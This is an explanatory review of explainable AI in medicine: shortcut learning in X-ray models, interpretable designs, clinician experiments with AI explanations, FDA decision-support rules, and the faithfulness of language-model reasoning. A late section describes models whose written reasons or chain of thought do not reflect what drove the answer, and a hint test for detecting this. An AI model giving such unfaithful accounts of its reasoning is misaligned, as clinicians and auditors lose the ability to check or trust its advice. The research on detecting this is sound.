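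DeGrave and colleagues had the advantages these participants lacked. They already suspected that the two data sources differed, the Spanish X-rays had confirmed that something was wrong, and the cues were visible. They also studied many images. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the system might seem to behave well on a few X-rays, but that the problems became clear only across many.

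Some shortcuts, such as image sharpness, have no location for a heat map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one such property. If one of these networks can separate the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but found none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Because it checks the data directly, a developer can use it before training a diagnostic model.

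### Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks

Rudin's argument implies that developers should build a readable image model instead of explaining an opaque one. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, distinguishes a strong version of this approach, which uses simple models throughout, from a moderate one, which combines deep learning with readable parts. Grote doubts that the strong version is feasible in clinical medicine and considers the moderate one more promising. Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are two designs of the moderate kind.

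A prototype network, the kind of image model Rudin proposes, stores a set of typical patches, called prototypes, for each finding. It converts a new X-ray into a grid of internal values and scores each finding by how closely areas of the X-ray resemble that finding's prototypes. The explanation for a score is that one area of the X-ray resembles a particular area of an earlier one.

Qiu describes CIPL, a prototype network for chest X-rays. After every pass through the training data, CIPL replaces each prototype with the most similar real patch from an X-ray labelled with the same finding, so a developer can always display the prototype. CIPL's average AUC of 0.828 is the best published result on the official split of the NIH dataset, compared with about 0.806 for a plain DenseNet-121. The more readable design has therefore not reduced accuracy on this task.

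A concept bottleneck makes the network base its diagnosis on concepts that specialists have chosen, such as an enlarged heart or fluid at the base of the lungs. The network first estimates the probability that each concept is present, and a simple second model then calculates the diagnosis from these estimates alone. In an invented example, the score for heart failure is twice the probability of an enlarged heart plus the probability of fluid. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 2.6. A radiologist who sees no fluid can set the second probability to zero, which lowers the score to 1.8. The drawback is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training images.

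In both designs a person can follow the last step, but an ordinary network still turns pixels into similarities or concepts. The names and pictures can therefore differ from what the network actually detects. A radiologist may see the shape of a shadow in a prototype while the network responds to its texture, and Grote cites evidence that networks rely on texture more than people do. An estimate labelled "fluid" may partly reflect the drainage tube used to remove it, so a radiologist who corrects that estimate would not be correcting a measure of fluid alone.

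Label errors are another problem. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Qiu cites a review in which a radiologist checked about 700 images from this dataset and one other and found that the labels often did not match what was visible. A patch that CIPL displays as typical of a finding could therefore come from a patient who did not have it. CIPL also marks the location of disease with averaged class activation maps, so its outlines may share the weaknesses of other heat maps.

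These are reasons to doubt prototypes and concepts, but they don't show how often either misleads. Developers can measure that by editing images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If erasing the tube but leaving the fluid lowers the estimate for fluid, the concept does not match its label. Until a developer has made such checks, a hospital should treat these networks as only partly transparent.

### Validation instead of explanation

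The medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that post-hoc explanations offer false reassurance about individual patients and should be replaced with rigorous validation. The results of Chapagai and colleagues support the first claim.

The philosopher Alex John London defends the second half by comparing models with drugs. In Grote's summary of London's position, doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that an explanation that sounds right may be wrong. London therefore wants developers to show, preferably in a randomised trial, that a model helps patients. If it does, he accepts that it is opaque.

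*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, co-authored by Ghassemi, proposes that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about its inner workings. The paper accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging. It mainly objects to explanations that accompany each prediction to win the user's trust.

Grote objects that a drug's effect often carries over from a trial to other hospitals, but a model's accuracy may not. An eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists in development could not grade many of the images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Chapagai and colleagues found that, with the same threshold, DenseNet-121 detected 42% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH and less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients there fairly well. These failures are a good argument for validating a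 model again at each hospital and resetting its thresholds, but they don't support the use of heat maps, which would not have corrected the threshold.

A better reply, from DeGrave and colleagues, is that a bad model can pass validation. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network can score well in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to examine a model with explanation methods before anyone uses it on patients.

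A randomised trial would still show whether patients benefit, as London could answer, but somebody must first decide that the model is safe enough for a trial. A model that had learned the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data would have passed any test on existing records, and a trial would have exposed the problem only by sending asthmatic patients home. This is a convincing reason to inspect a model before a trial. It doesn't support showing a heat map beside every prediction once the model is in use, so the advocates of validation are right on that point.

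### Who can use a heat map

Developers and auditors can use heat maps, provided they treat what they find as suspicions to test. They can collect maps for hundreds of X-rays, look for highlighted markers, borders and hardware, and edit the images to find out whether the network depends on these features. They have time to do this and can change the model or the data. They also need tests for image sharpness, the patient's sex and other cues that a heat map cannot show.

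For a radiologist reading one X-ray, a heat map can at best suggest where to look again. Grote notes that the map doesn't show what the clinician should see there, so it doesn't settle what an ambiguous shadow is. A plausible map should not count as independent support for the prediction. The radiologist would benefit more from the model's confidence and a record of how often findings at that level of confidence have been right at that hospital. Finding out how clinicians respond to explanations requires experiments on their decisions.

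Patients gain little from a heat map they cannot interpret. Grote argues that reading one is too great a burden for them, and would rather have the clinician or a consent form explain how the system works. A patient who asks whether the finding is correct needs an answer from someone who has looked at the X-ray itself.

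## Clinicians given explanations: experiments on their decisions

A heat map can look plausible even when the prediction it explains is wrong, but a clinician who knows the patient might notice problems that a plausibility score doesn't reflect. Several research teams have compared the diagnoses clinicians make when given AI advice with different explanations or with none.

### Biased advice about respiratory failure

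Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to identify the cause of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs fail to keep the blood supplied with oxygen. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

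Each clinician read nine short case descriptions, according to The Hospitalist. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that six of them came with AI predictions. A randomly chosen group of 226 clinicians saw a heat map with each prediction, and the other 231 saw the prediction alone.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Syfrah, which reproduces the trial's registration, describes one version of the biased model that always rated heart failure as highly likely if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, but gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses. Another version rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, that are unrelated to pneumonia.

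Without AI, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points. Three of the figures come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, and the drop in accuracy with biased advice and explanations comes from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Advice | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
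|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | about −9 |

The biased advice caused the nine-point fall among clinicians who saw heat maps. Performance fell by about eleven points among those who saw no explanation, so the heat maps recovered about two points. The nine-point fall is sometimes quoted without this comparison, which can give the impression that the explanations caused it.

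The clinicians did poorly even though the warning was clearly visible. Jabbour's account is that a clinician has to understand both what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself. Someone who sees colour on the collarbones has to know that the colour marks what influenced the prediction, recognise that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the model is using age in place of disease. The clinicians saw only three biased cases among nine and mostly did not reach that conclusion.

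The clinicians read case descriptions and could not examine the patient or order another test, so the size of the drop may differ on a hospital ward.

### Trust, accuracy and error detection

Studies of explanations often conflate three outcomes. Stated trust is how much confidence people say they have in a system. Accuracy when the system is right shows whether people use good advice. Error detection is how often people reach the correct answer when the system's advice is wrong, and its opposite is overreliance.

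*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes a related distinction between trust, a state of mind, and reliance, practical dependence on a system. A physician can distrust a system and still follow it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

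Average accuracy mixes the second and third outcomes:

average accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × d

Here r is the share of cases the system gets right, a is people's accuracy in those cases, and d is their accuracy in the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a hospital tries two explanations.

| | Correct when the system is right (80 cases) | Correct when it is wrong (20 cases) | Correct overall |
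|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 5 | 77 |
| Explanation B | 72 | 2 | 74 |

Explanation A raises clinicians' average accuracy by eight points by making the system's good advice more convincing, but they still catch only a quarter of its errors. Explanation B raises average accuracy by five points, but the share of errors clinicians catch falls to a tenth.

The difference matters when the system gets worse, as X-ray models often do at a new hospital. If it is right in only 40 of 100 cases and clinicians behave as before, they will be correct in 47 cases with no explanation, 51 with explanation A and 42 with explanation B. Explanation B looked helpful in the original trial, but here it makes clinicians less accurate.

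Clinicians' responses to Jabbour's standard predictions measured something like the last column of the table. Their responses to the biased predictions came closer to measuring error detection, without fully measuring it, because a biased prediction of pneumonia for an 85-year-old can be right by luck.

### Radiologists and other physicians

An explanation may help physicians who seldom read X-rays more than it helps radiologists. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested 222 physicians, who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the diagnoses came with a mark on the image showing where the condition was visible. The researchers also varied whether the diagnoses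 were labeled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist.

They analysed six of the eight cases. One patient was healthy, so there was nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the marks from another case.

| Effect of the marks | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | +3.41% (p = 0.120) | +5.66% (p = 0.042) |
| Rating of the advice's quality, from 1 to 7 | +0.11 (p = 0.195) | +0.24 (p = 0.011) |

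The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the marks had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, the marks helped the other physicians, but there isn't enough evidence to say they helped radiologists.

These results don't show that the two groups differ. The gap between 3.41% and 5.66% is small, and the main analysis did not test whether the effect of the marks depended on expertise. In the hardest of the six cases, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably as well. The safer reading is that showing people where to look helps when they would otherwise have missed something, which happens more often to non-specialists.

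The benefit of marks may also depend on how the advice is labelled. In the fitted statistical model, marks raised a non-radiologist physician's chance of a correct diagnosis from about 85% to 93% when the advice was attributed to a radiologist, but only from about 92% to 94% when it was attributed to AI. This difference could be chance (p = 0.139), but the evidence that marks help is still weaker for AI advice than the headline result suggests.

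All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the experiment measured only a, accuracy when the system is right. The marks also pointed to the disease itself, whereas a network's heat map often does not.

Real heat maps have helped specialists less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain over the prediction alone.

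### Pointing to a region or showing similar cases

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared local explanations, which pointed to an area of the X-ray, with global ones, which showed similar images from earlier patients, much as a prototype network does. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 132 of the 220 participating physicians were radiologists. The others worked in internal or emergency medicine. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that each physician read eight X-rays alongside the patient's history and advice from a simulated assistant that performed about as well as experts.

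The format of the explanations changed the physicians' diagnostic performance and trust, even when they were not aware of it. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, physicians who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than those who saw global ones.

Being more receptive to advice helps physicians only when the advice is good. When RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, announced it, Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, said that relying too much on the computer is a problem "because AI is not always right". A format that makes physicians quicker to accept advice could be either explanation A or explanation B in the example above, and the only way to tell is to look at how they respond to wrong advice. Asking them which format they find more convincing will not settle it, since they may not notice the influence.

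Other explanation formats have shown the same tension. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats for written explanations. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of alternative diagnoses, a familiar clinical format, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

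An explanation may also help clinicians catch one kind of error but not another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used a system that estimates from scans how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check whether the system had identified a tumour site correctly, but did not show how it derived the stage from those sites. These findings come partly from interviews, so they describe which errors the radiologists thought they could catch.

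### Sleep scorers and the timing of advice

All these experiments used prepared cases and showed the advice at a fixed point. Kraft and colleagues instead had eight professional sleep scorers do their ordinary work and varied when the AI assisted them.

The scorers mark arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep visible in a recording of brain activity. Doctors use the number per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each scorer scored about three hours of sleep from each of four patients, in one of four conditions. The system's suggestions appeared either from the start or only after the scorer had finished alone, as a quality check. They came with or without explanations, which included feature attributions for the ten most influential signals, a running trace of the system's confidence, and the threshold for reporting an arousal.

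Kraft and colleagues call the explained version "white box". The model is a neural network in both versions, and the attributions are post-hoc, so the study does not test a transparent model.

Judging the results takes a standard of correctness, and the scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore used two standards. One was a consensus built from the scorers' own unaided marks and the hospital's original ones. The other was the hospital's marks alone, which came from the same dataset that had trained the system. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of true arousals that the scorer found:

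F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares the scorers' work before and after the quality check.

| | F1 against the consensus | F1 against the hospital's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers alone | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Scorers with the system | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| System alone | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The system greatly improved the scorers' agreement with the hospital's marks but made no difference to their agreement with the consensus. The scorers had moved towards the style of marking that the system had learned. That is valuable if a clinic wants its staff to follow that style, but it isn't evidence that the scorers became more correct.

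The scorers' individual changes explain the lack of improvement. Judged by the consensus standard, each scorer ended up with an average of about 13 more correct arousals and about 34 more false ones. They accepted many of the system's suggestions and rarely deleted their own marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell which suggestions were correct.

This comparison is slightly biased against the system, because the scorers' unaided marks had helped to form the consensus. The system was also designed to favour recall, so it proposed many false arousals that people had to reject. But rejecting them was the task, and an explanation meant as a safeguard should have helped people do it.

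### Did the explanations help the scorers?

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 18% overall and by about 30% in the quality check. Both figures use the hospital's marks as the standard and are relative, because the researchers divided the scorers' F1 by the F1 of the system alone on the same recording.

| Condition | Scorers with the system | System alone | Ratio | Median time |
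|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality check, explanations | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |
| Quality check, no explanations | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| From the start, explanations | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| From the start, no explanations | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |

The 30% is the increase from 0.69 to 0.90. Much of it arises because the system happened to do worse on the recording with explanations, which makes the scorers look better by comparison. The scorers' own F1 was 13% higher in that condition, but when suggestions were available from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without. Averaged over both timings, their F1 was about 0.57 with explanations and 0.55 without.

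A more basic problem is that every scorer saw the same patient in a given condition, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from differences between patients. The comparison of timing has the same problem. Scorers undercounted arousals by about 24 percentage points less when they used the system as a quality check, but the two patients they scored that way were different from the two in the other conditions, and the system missed fewer of their arousals.

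One comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same patients before and after the check. It measures how close each scorer's total count came to the hospital's. The average score on this measure rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with explanations and from 0.73 to 0.78 without them. Neither gain was statistically significant with eight people.

Explanations had a clearer effect on time, roughly doubling the median at either point in the workflow. Scorers were asked to engage with the explanations as part of the protocol, and they sped up with practice, so routine use might add less time.

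### Stated trust

On a scale from 1 to 10, the sleep scorers rated their trust in the system at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for confidence in their own manual scoring. All eight said that the explanations were completely understandable and helped them to check suggestions, but their checking was ineffective when measured against the consensus.

The scorer who trusted the system most accepted most of its suggestions and said it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. But by the consensus standard, their false arousals rose from 156 to 236, and only about a quarter of their final marks were correct. In their last session, with suggestions from the start and no explanations, they looked only at the stretches the system had flagged and finished in five minutes. Despite this overreliance, they got the best result of anyone in that condition, because the system did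 well on that recording.

The average plausibility rating was 8.5 out of 10, even though the explanations contained a possible warning. A chart showed that breathing and pulse had the most influence on the system, but professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain recording. One scorer remarked that the system used very different data from what a human evaluator normally looks at, and another wanted it to prioritize changes in the brain signal.

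The scorers could not tell whether the network really depended on breathing and pulse or the attributions were inaccurate. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution method may produce artefacts for some signals.

In other studies, explanations do not reliably increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) reviewed seven studies of medical imaging and found a significant positive link between explanations and trust in four, limited or no effect in two and no clear conclusion in one. Trust also depends little on whether the system and the clinician cite the same evidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features of a skin lesion cited by clinicians with those cited by an AI system. When both had reached the same diagnosis, the correlation between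 shared features and trust was only 0.087, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

### How typical are these experiments?

These experiments are unusual among evaluations of explanations because they recruit medical professionals and measure their decisions. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20% of evaluations involved users, and about 5% involved real users doing their real task.

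Medicine has more user studies, but they take some searching to find. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed the results to 274 papers on healthcare applications. Of these, 84 had no evaluation with users, 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself, and 18 had participants without the relevant knowledge, such as lay people predicting breast cancer. These and other exclusions left 82 studies.

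Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues observe that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance usually means average accuracy, so a study can measure all three without measuring error detection.

They also left out studies with a simulated AI, arguing that real models and explanation methods have limitations of their own. That rule would exclude the experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Its drawback is that simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the advice is wrong, though Jabbour's team got the same control by training biased models.

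Study quality is also a concern. The medical imaging review that describes the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust. Another compared three types of explanation and found that counterfactuals did best for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its 118 participants were not experts.

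### Requirements for expertise, timing and format

The firmest conclusion is that a hospital should not rely on clinicians to discover a model's bias from explanations of single predictions. Developers and auditors should be responsible for finding such faults. The evidence is Jabbour's experiment, which was large, tested practising clinicians, and used heat maps that pointed at the fault.

The results support marking where a finding is for physicians who are not radiologists, provided the system is accurate at their hospital and the mark falls on the disease. They don't justify assuming that radiologists don't need this help. They also don't establish whether non-specialists, who may gain most from correct advice, are also the most likely to be misled by wrong advice.

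There is a reasonable case for having clinicians record their own reading before they see the system's, because this preserves an independent opinion. Kraft and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think first. But six of the eight sleep scorers preferred to have suggestions from the start, and using the suggestions afterward as a quality check took about twice as long. Eight people and four recordings are too few to show how much accuracy the extra time adds. Kraft and colleagues suggest that a clinic could reserve the check for difficult cases and audits.

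Explanation formats need testing in each setting, and the test should include a group that gets accuracy figures instead of an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a test with 121 participants. One group saw information about the system's performance, another saw feature contributions and a third saw examples. Each group detected 60% to 62% of infections on average, compared with 10% when participants used a standard clinical rule. The explanations gave no visible advantage over the performance figures, which take less work to produce.

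Such a test also needs enough cases in which the system's advice is wrong. Suppose clinicians catch 25% of a system's errors, and a hospital wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 35%. By a standard calculation, the hospital would need about 325 readings of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If every clinician reads eight such cases, each group needs about 41 clinicians, and more in practice, because readings by the same person tend to resemble each other. If the system is wrong only one time in ten, errors would accumulate very slowly, so researchers have to plant them.

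Researchers can also give clinicians faulty explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the explanations of recommended insulin doses in ten cases, so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution, and did not tell the physicians. If physicians are as confident with the shuffled explanations as with the real ones, they are not using what the explanations contain.

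## US rules for clinical decision support, and language models as advisers

In the experiments on clinicians, many accepted wrong advice even when an explanation pointed to the fault. Yet under US law, some software is not regulated as a medical device if its developer intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

The rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies the rule. The consultancy Innolitics reproduces the guidance text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The guidance does not bind developers, who may satisfy the law in other ways.

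### Four criteria for exemption

Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
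3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The first criterion excludes every system that reads chest X-rays, however good its explanations are. A program that works from the radiologist's written report can still qualify, because the FDA counts the report as medical information. The FDA also counts a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats a stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, which the first criterion excludes.

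Under the third criterion, software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption, which depends on a reader with the training to disagree with the advice. A hospital could not use the exemption to send discharged patients a letter containing a counterfactual explanation and advice, even if the patients understood it perfectly.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it.

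### What the clinician should be able to review

The FDA makes four recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. The first is to state the product's purpose, which professionals should use it and which patients it is for. A pediatrician can then see that a program for adults with kidney failure is not meant for her patients.

The developer should also list the medical information that the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain each input, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. For example, if a risk calculation assumes a resting blood pressure, the clinician needs to know that a reading taken after climbing the stairs will distort the result.

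The third recommendation is a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. It has three parts:

- The general approach, such as a statistical model, an expert panel or machine learning.
- The data, in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients and whether the developer tested the algorithm on separate data.
- The results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance varies or nobody has tested it.

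Finally, the output should include what is known and unknown about the individual patient. If a laboratory value is missing or looks corrupted, the clinician should be told before acting on the advice. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline.

These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", so the rule does not require a transparent model. A neural network could meet the fourth criterion if its developer supplied the right information. The 40-leaf readmission tree, though transparent, could fail it if the supplier did not say which hospitals the data came from or how often the tree is wrong. A nurse could follow every question in the tree and still not know whether it works for patients like hers.

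In one of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA would still treat it as a device, for three reasons. The clinician doesn't learn which information the program takes from the record. She isn't told whether the development and validation data were independent, or how cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. She can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

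A feature attribution could supply those variables. But none of the four recommendations is to provide evidence that such an explanation is faithful to the model, so a developer could follow all of them and display an untested attribution. This is a serious omission because people easily accept plausible explanations.

### Long-term risk and the next 24 hours

In one of the FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for this program. It does intend to oversee the program in another example, which has the same functions but predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

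The examples appear under the third criterion, where the FDA normally expects software to offer options instead of one specific output. When only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion, meaning that it chooses not to enforce the requirements. The long-term program relies on that discretion, so its position is less secure than that of software the statute exempts outright. The program would no longer qualify if it also used genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

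The FDA treats critical, time-sensitive decisions differently under the fourth criterion, mainly because clinicians facing them are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency also considers how far the software automates the decision, because people tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. They may follow incorrect advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared. The FDA expects both errors to become more common under time pressure.

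The same pattern holds for lung transplants. A program that helps plan the transplant by estimating the risk of death within 90 days and within a year can qualify for the allowance. A program does not qualify if it predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements so that staff can intervene immediately.

This affects the hospital that was choosing between a points score and a tree ensemble for its sepsis alert. The guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as a device. Both models would count as devices, since the nurse has only a minute or two with either one. Transparency may still help the committee that audits the alert, but it would not exempt the software.

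Clinicians may miss errors in the advice even when they have time to review it. The sleep scorers had time to study the explanations and still accepted many false suggestions. The fourth criterion is that the software is intended to make independent review possible, and the guidance says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A hospital should want stronger evidence, such as a count of the errors its own clinicians catch.

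The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter. It treated a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, as the output of a device. It also excluded support for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The 2026 version permits some single recommendations through enforcement discretion and moves the general rule on urgency to the fourth criterion.

The FDA issued the new text on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. According to the revision note that Innolitics reproduces, the replacement was a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making on two pages to match the January update.

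### Can a language model explain its own advice?

When a doctor asks a large language model (a neural network that generates text) for treatment options, it can also write a paragraph of reasons, which looks like the plain-language basis the FDA has in mind. The table compares such a model with a program that the guidance accepts as exempt, which lists treatment options for kidney failure from clinical guidelines. The guidance doesn't cover language models used this way, so the table's assessments of them are inferences.

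| What the FDA recommends | Guideline program | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Stated, and the decision is not urgent | The developer can state them, but users can ask about anything |
| Inputs | Diagnosis, test results and demographics | Whatever the clinician types or pastes in |
| Method, data and validation | The guidelines, with the studies behind them | The developer can report tests, but may know little about the training data |
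| Knowns and unknowns for this patient | How the patient matches each criterion, and which data are missing | The model can write such a list, but the list may not reflect what it used |

The third row is difficult because many products build on another company's model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that device makers often have limited information about such a model's training data and design. Similar questions can also produce different answers, so two doctors who ask similar questions may be given different reasons.

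The last row depends on fidelity. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) examines chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Generating this text lets the model do more computation and can make the answer more accurate, but the text does not necessarily describe that computation. The paper cites several studies in which it was not always faithful.

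Products often hide the chain of thought, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". In Sokol and Vogt's terms, the summary and the answer have different provenance because they come from different models. A clinician who reads the summary cannot tell what the smaller model left out.

Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes whether a language model's explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer, correct about the facts, and plausible to its audience. In an invented case, a model recommends drug A and explains that the patient's poor kidney function rules out drug B. The kidney results are real and the argument is medically sound. But the model chose drug A because the referral letter mentioned it first, and would have chosen it whatever the kidney results were. The explanation is therefore correct and plausible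 but not faithful.

Researchers can look for such cases by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasons mention it. Suppose a hospital records a model's diagnoses for 200 case descriptions. It then adds a sentence to each case saying that a colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the model changes its diagnosis to a clot in 40 of them. If the written reasons mention the colleague in 12 of those 40, the disclosure rate is 30%. In the other 28, the doctor reads a medical argument for a diagnosis that the model adopted because of the hint.

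Even a high disclosure rate would be limited evidence, because the test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. The model's explanations might reliably include a colleague's opinion but never the patient's age, even if the model gives different advice to older patients. The hospital would have to test each influence it is worried about and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

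### What counts as the basis for a recommendation?

The statute's word "basis" can mean what caused the software to give a recommendation, or the medical evidence that justifies it. For the kidney program, these are the same, because it recommends a treatment when the patient meets a guideline criterion, and the guideline is also the justification.

A language model's justification for a recommendation can differ from the reason the model proposed it. The guidance can be read as asking for either, since it asks for background on the underlying sources and also says that clinicians benefit from understanding how the logic was applied to the patient. A doctor deciding on a treatment may need only the justification. If she can confirm from the kidney results and a guideline that drug A is right for her patient, it matters little to her why the model proposed it.

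An auditor needs to know what caused the model's output. Someone checking whether a language model favours the first drug in a letter, or treats older patients differently, would learn little from the reasons it gives, however well argued. At best, an auditor can use those reasons to form suspicions to test, as developers of X-ray systems can use heat maps.

The doctor can check the reasons in the model's answer, but the answer may leave out a reason against the advice. Her review is therefore less independent if she starts from the model's argument than if she starts from the patient's record.

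### How readers respond to written reasons

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations help people tell good advice from bad. In the study, 240 people with experience of used cars, none of them professional dealers or appraisers, judged whether the prices in online advertisements were reasonable. A language model, GPT-5.1, had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's advice was right exactly 75% of the time.

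Half of the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice. In a separate split, half saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall conclusion.

| | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without written explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With written explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
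| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow correct advice but did not detectably change how often they overrode wrong advice. Participants' accuracy rose by about three percentage points, mainly because they agreed with the model more often and the model was usually right. If the model had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have been about half a percentage point.

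The separate assessments did more harm because, although they also increased agreement with correct advice, they significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode. Participants treated agreement between the photographs and the specifications as a sign that the verdict was right, although the model was right 75% of the time either way. Seeing the two assessments conflict did not change people's decisions.

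People in every group were also less accurate than the model alone. They decided correctly in 62% to 67% of cases, and would have reached 75% by always following the advice. But they would then have caught none of the model's errors, and catching errors is the clinician's task under the fourth criterion.

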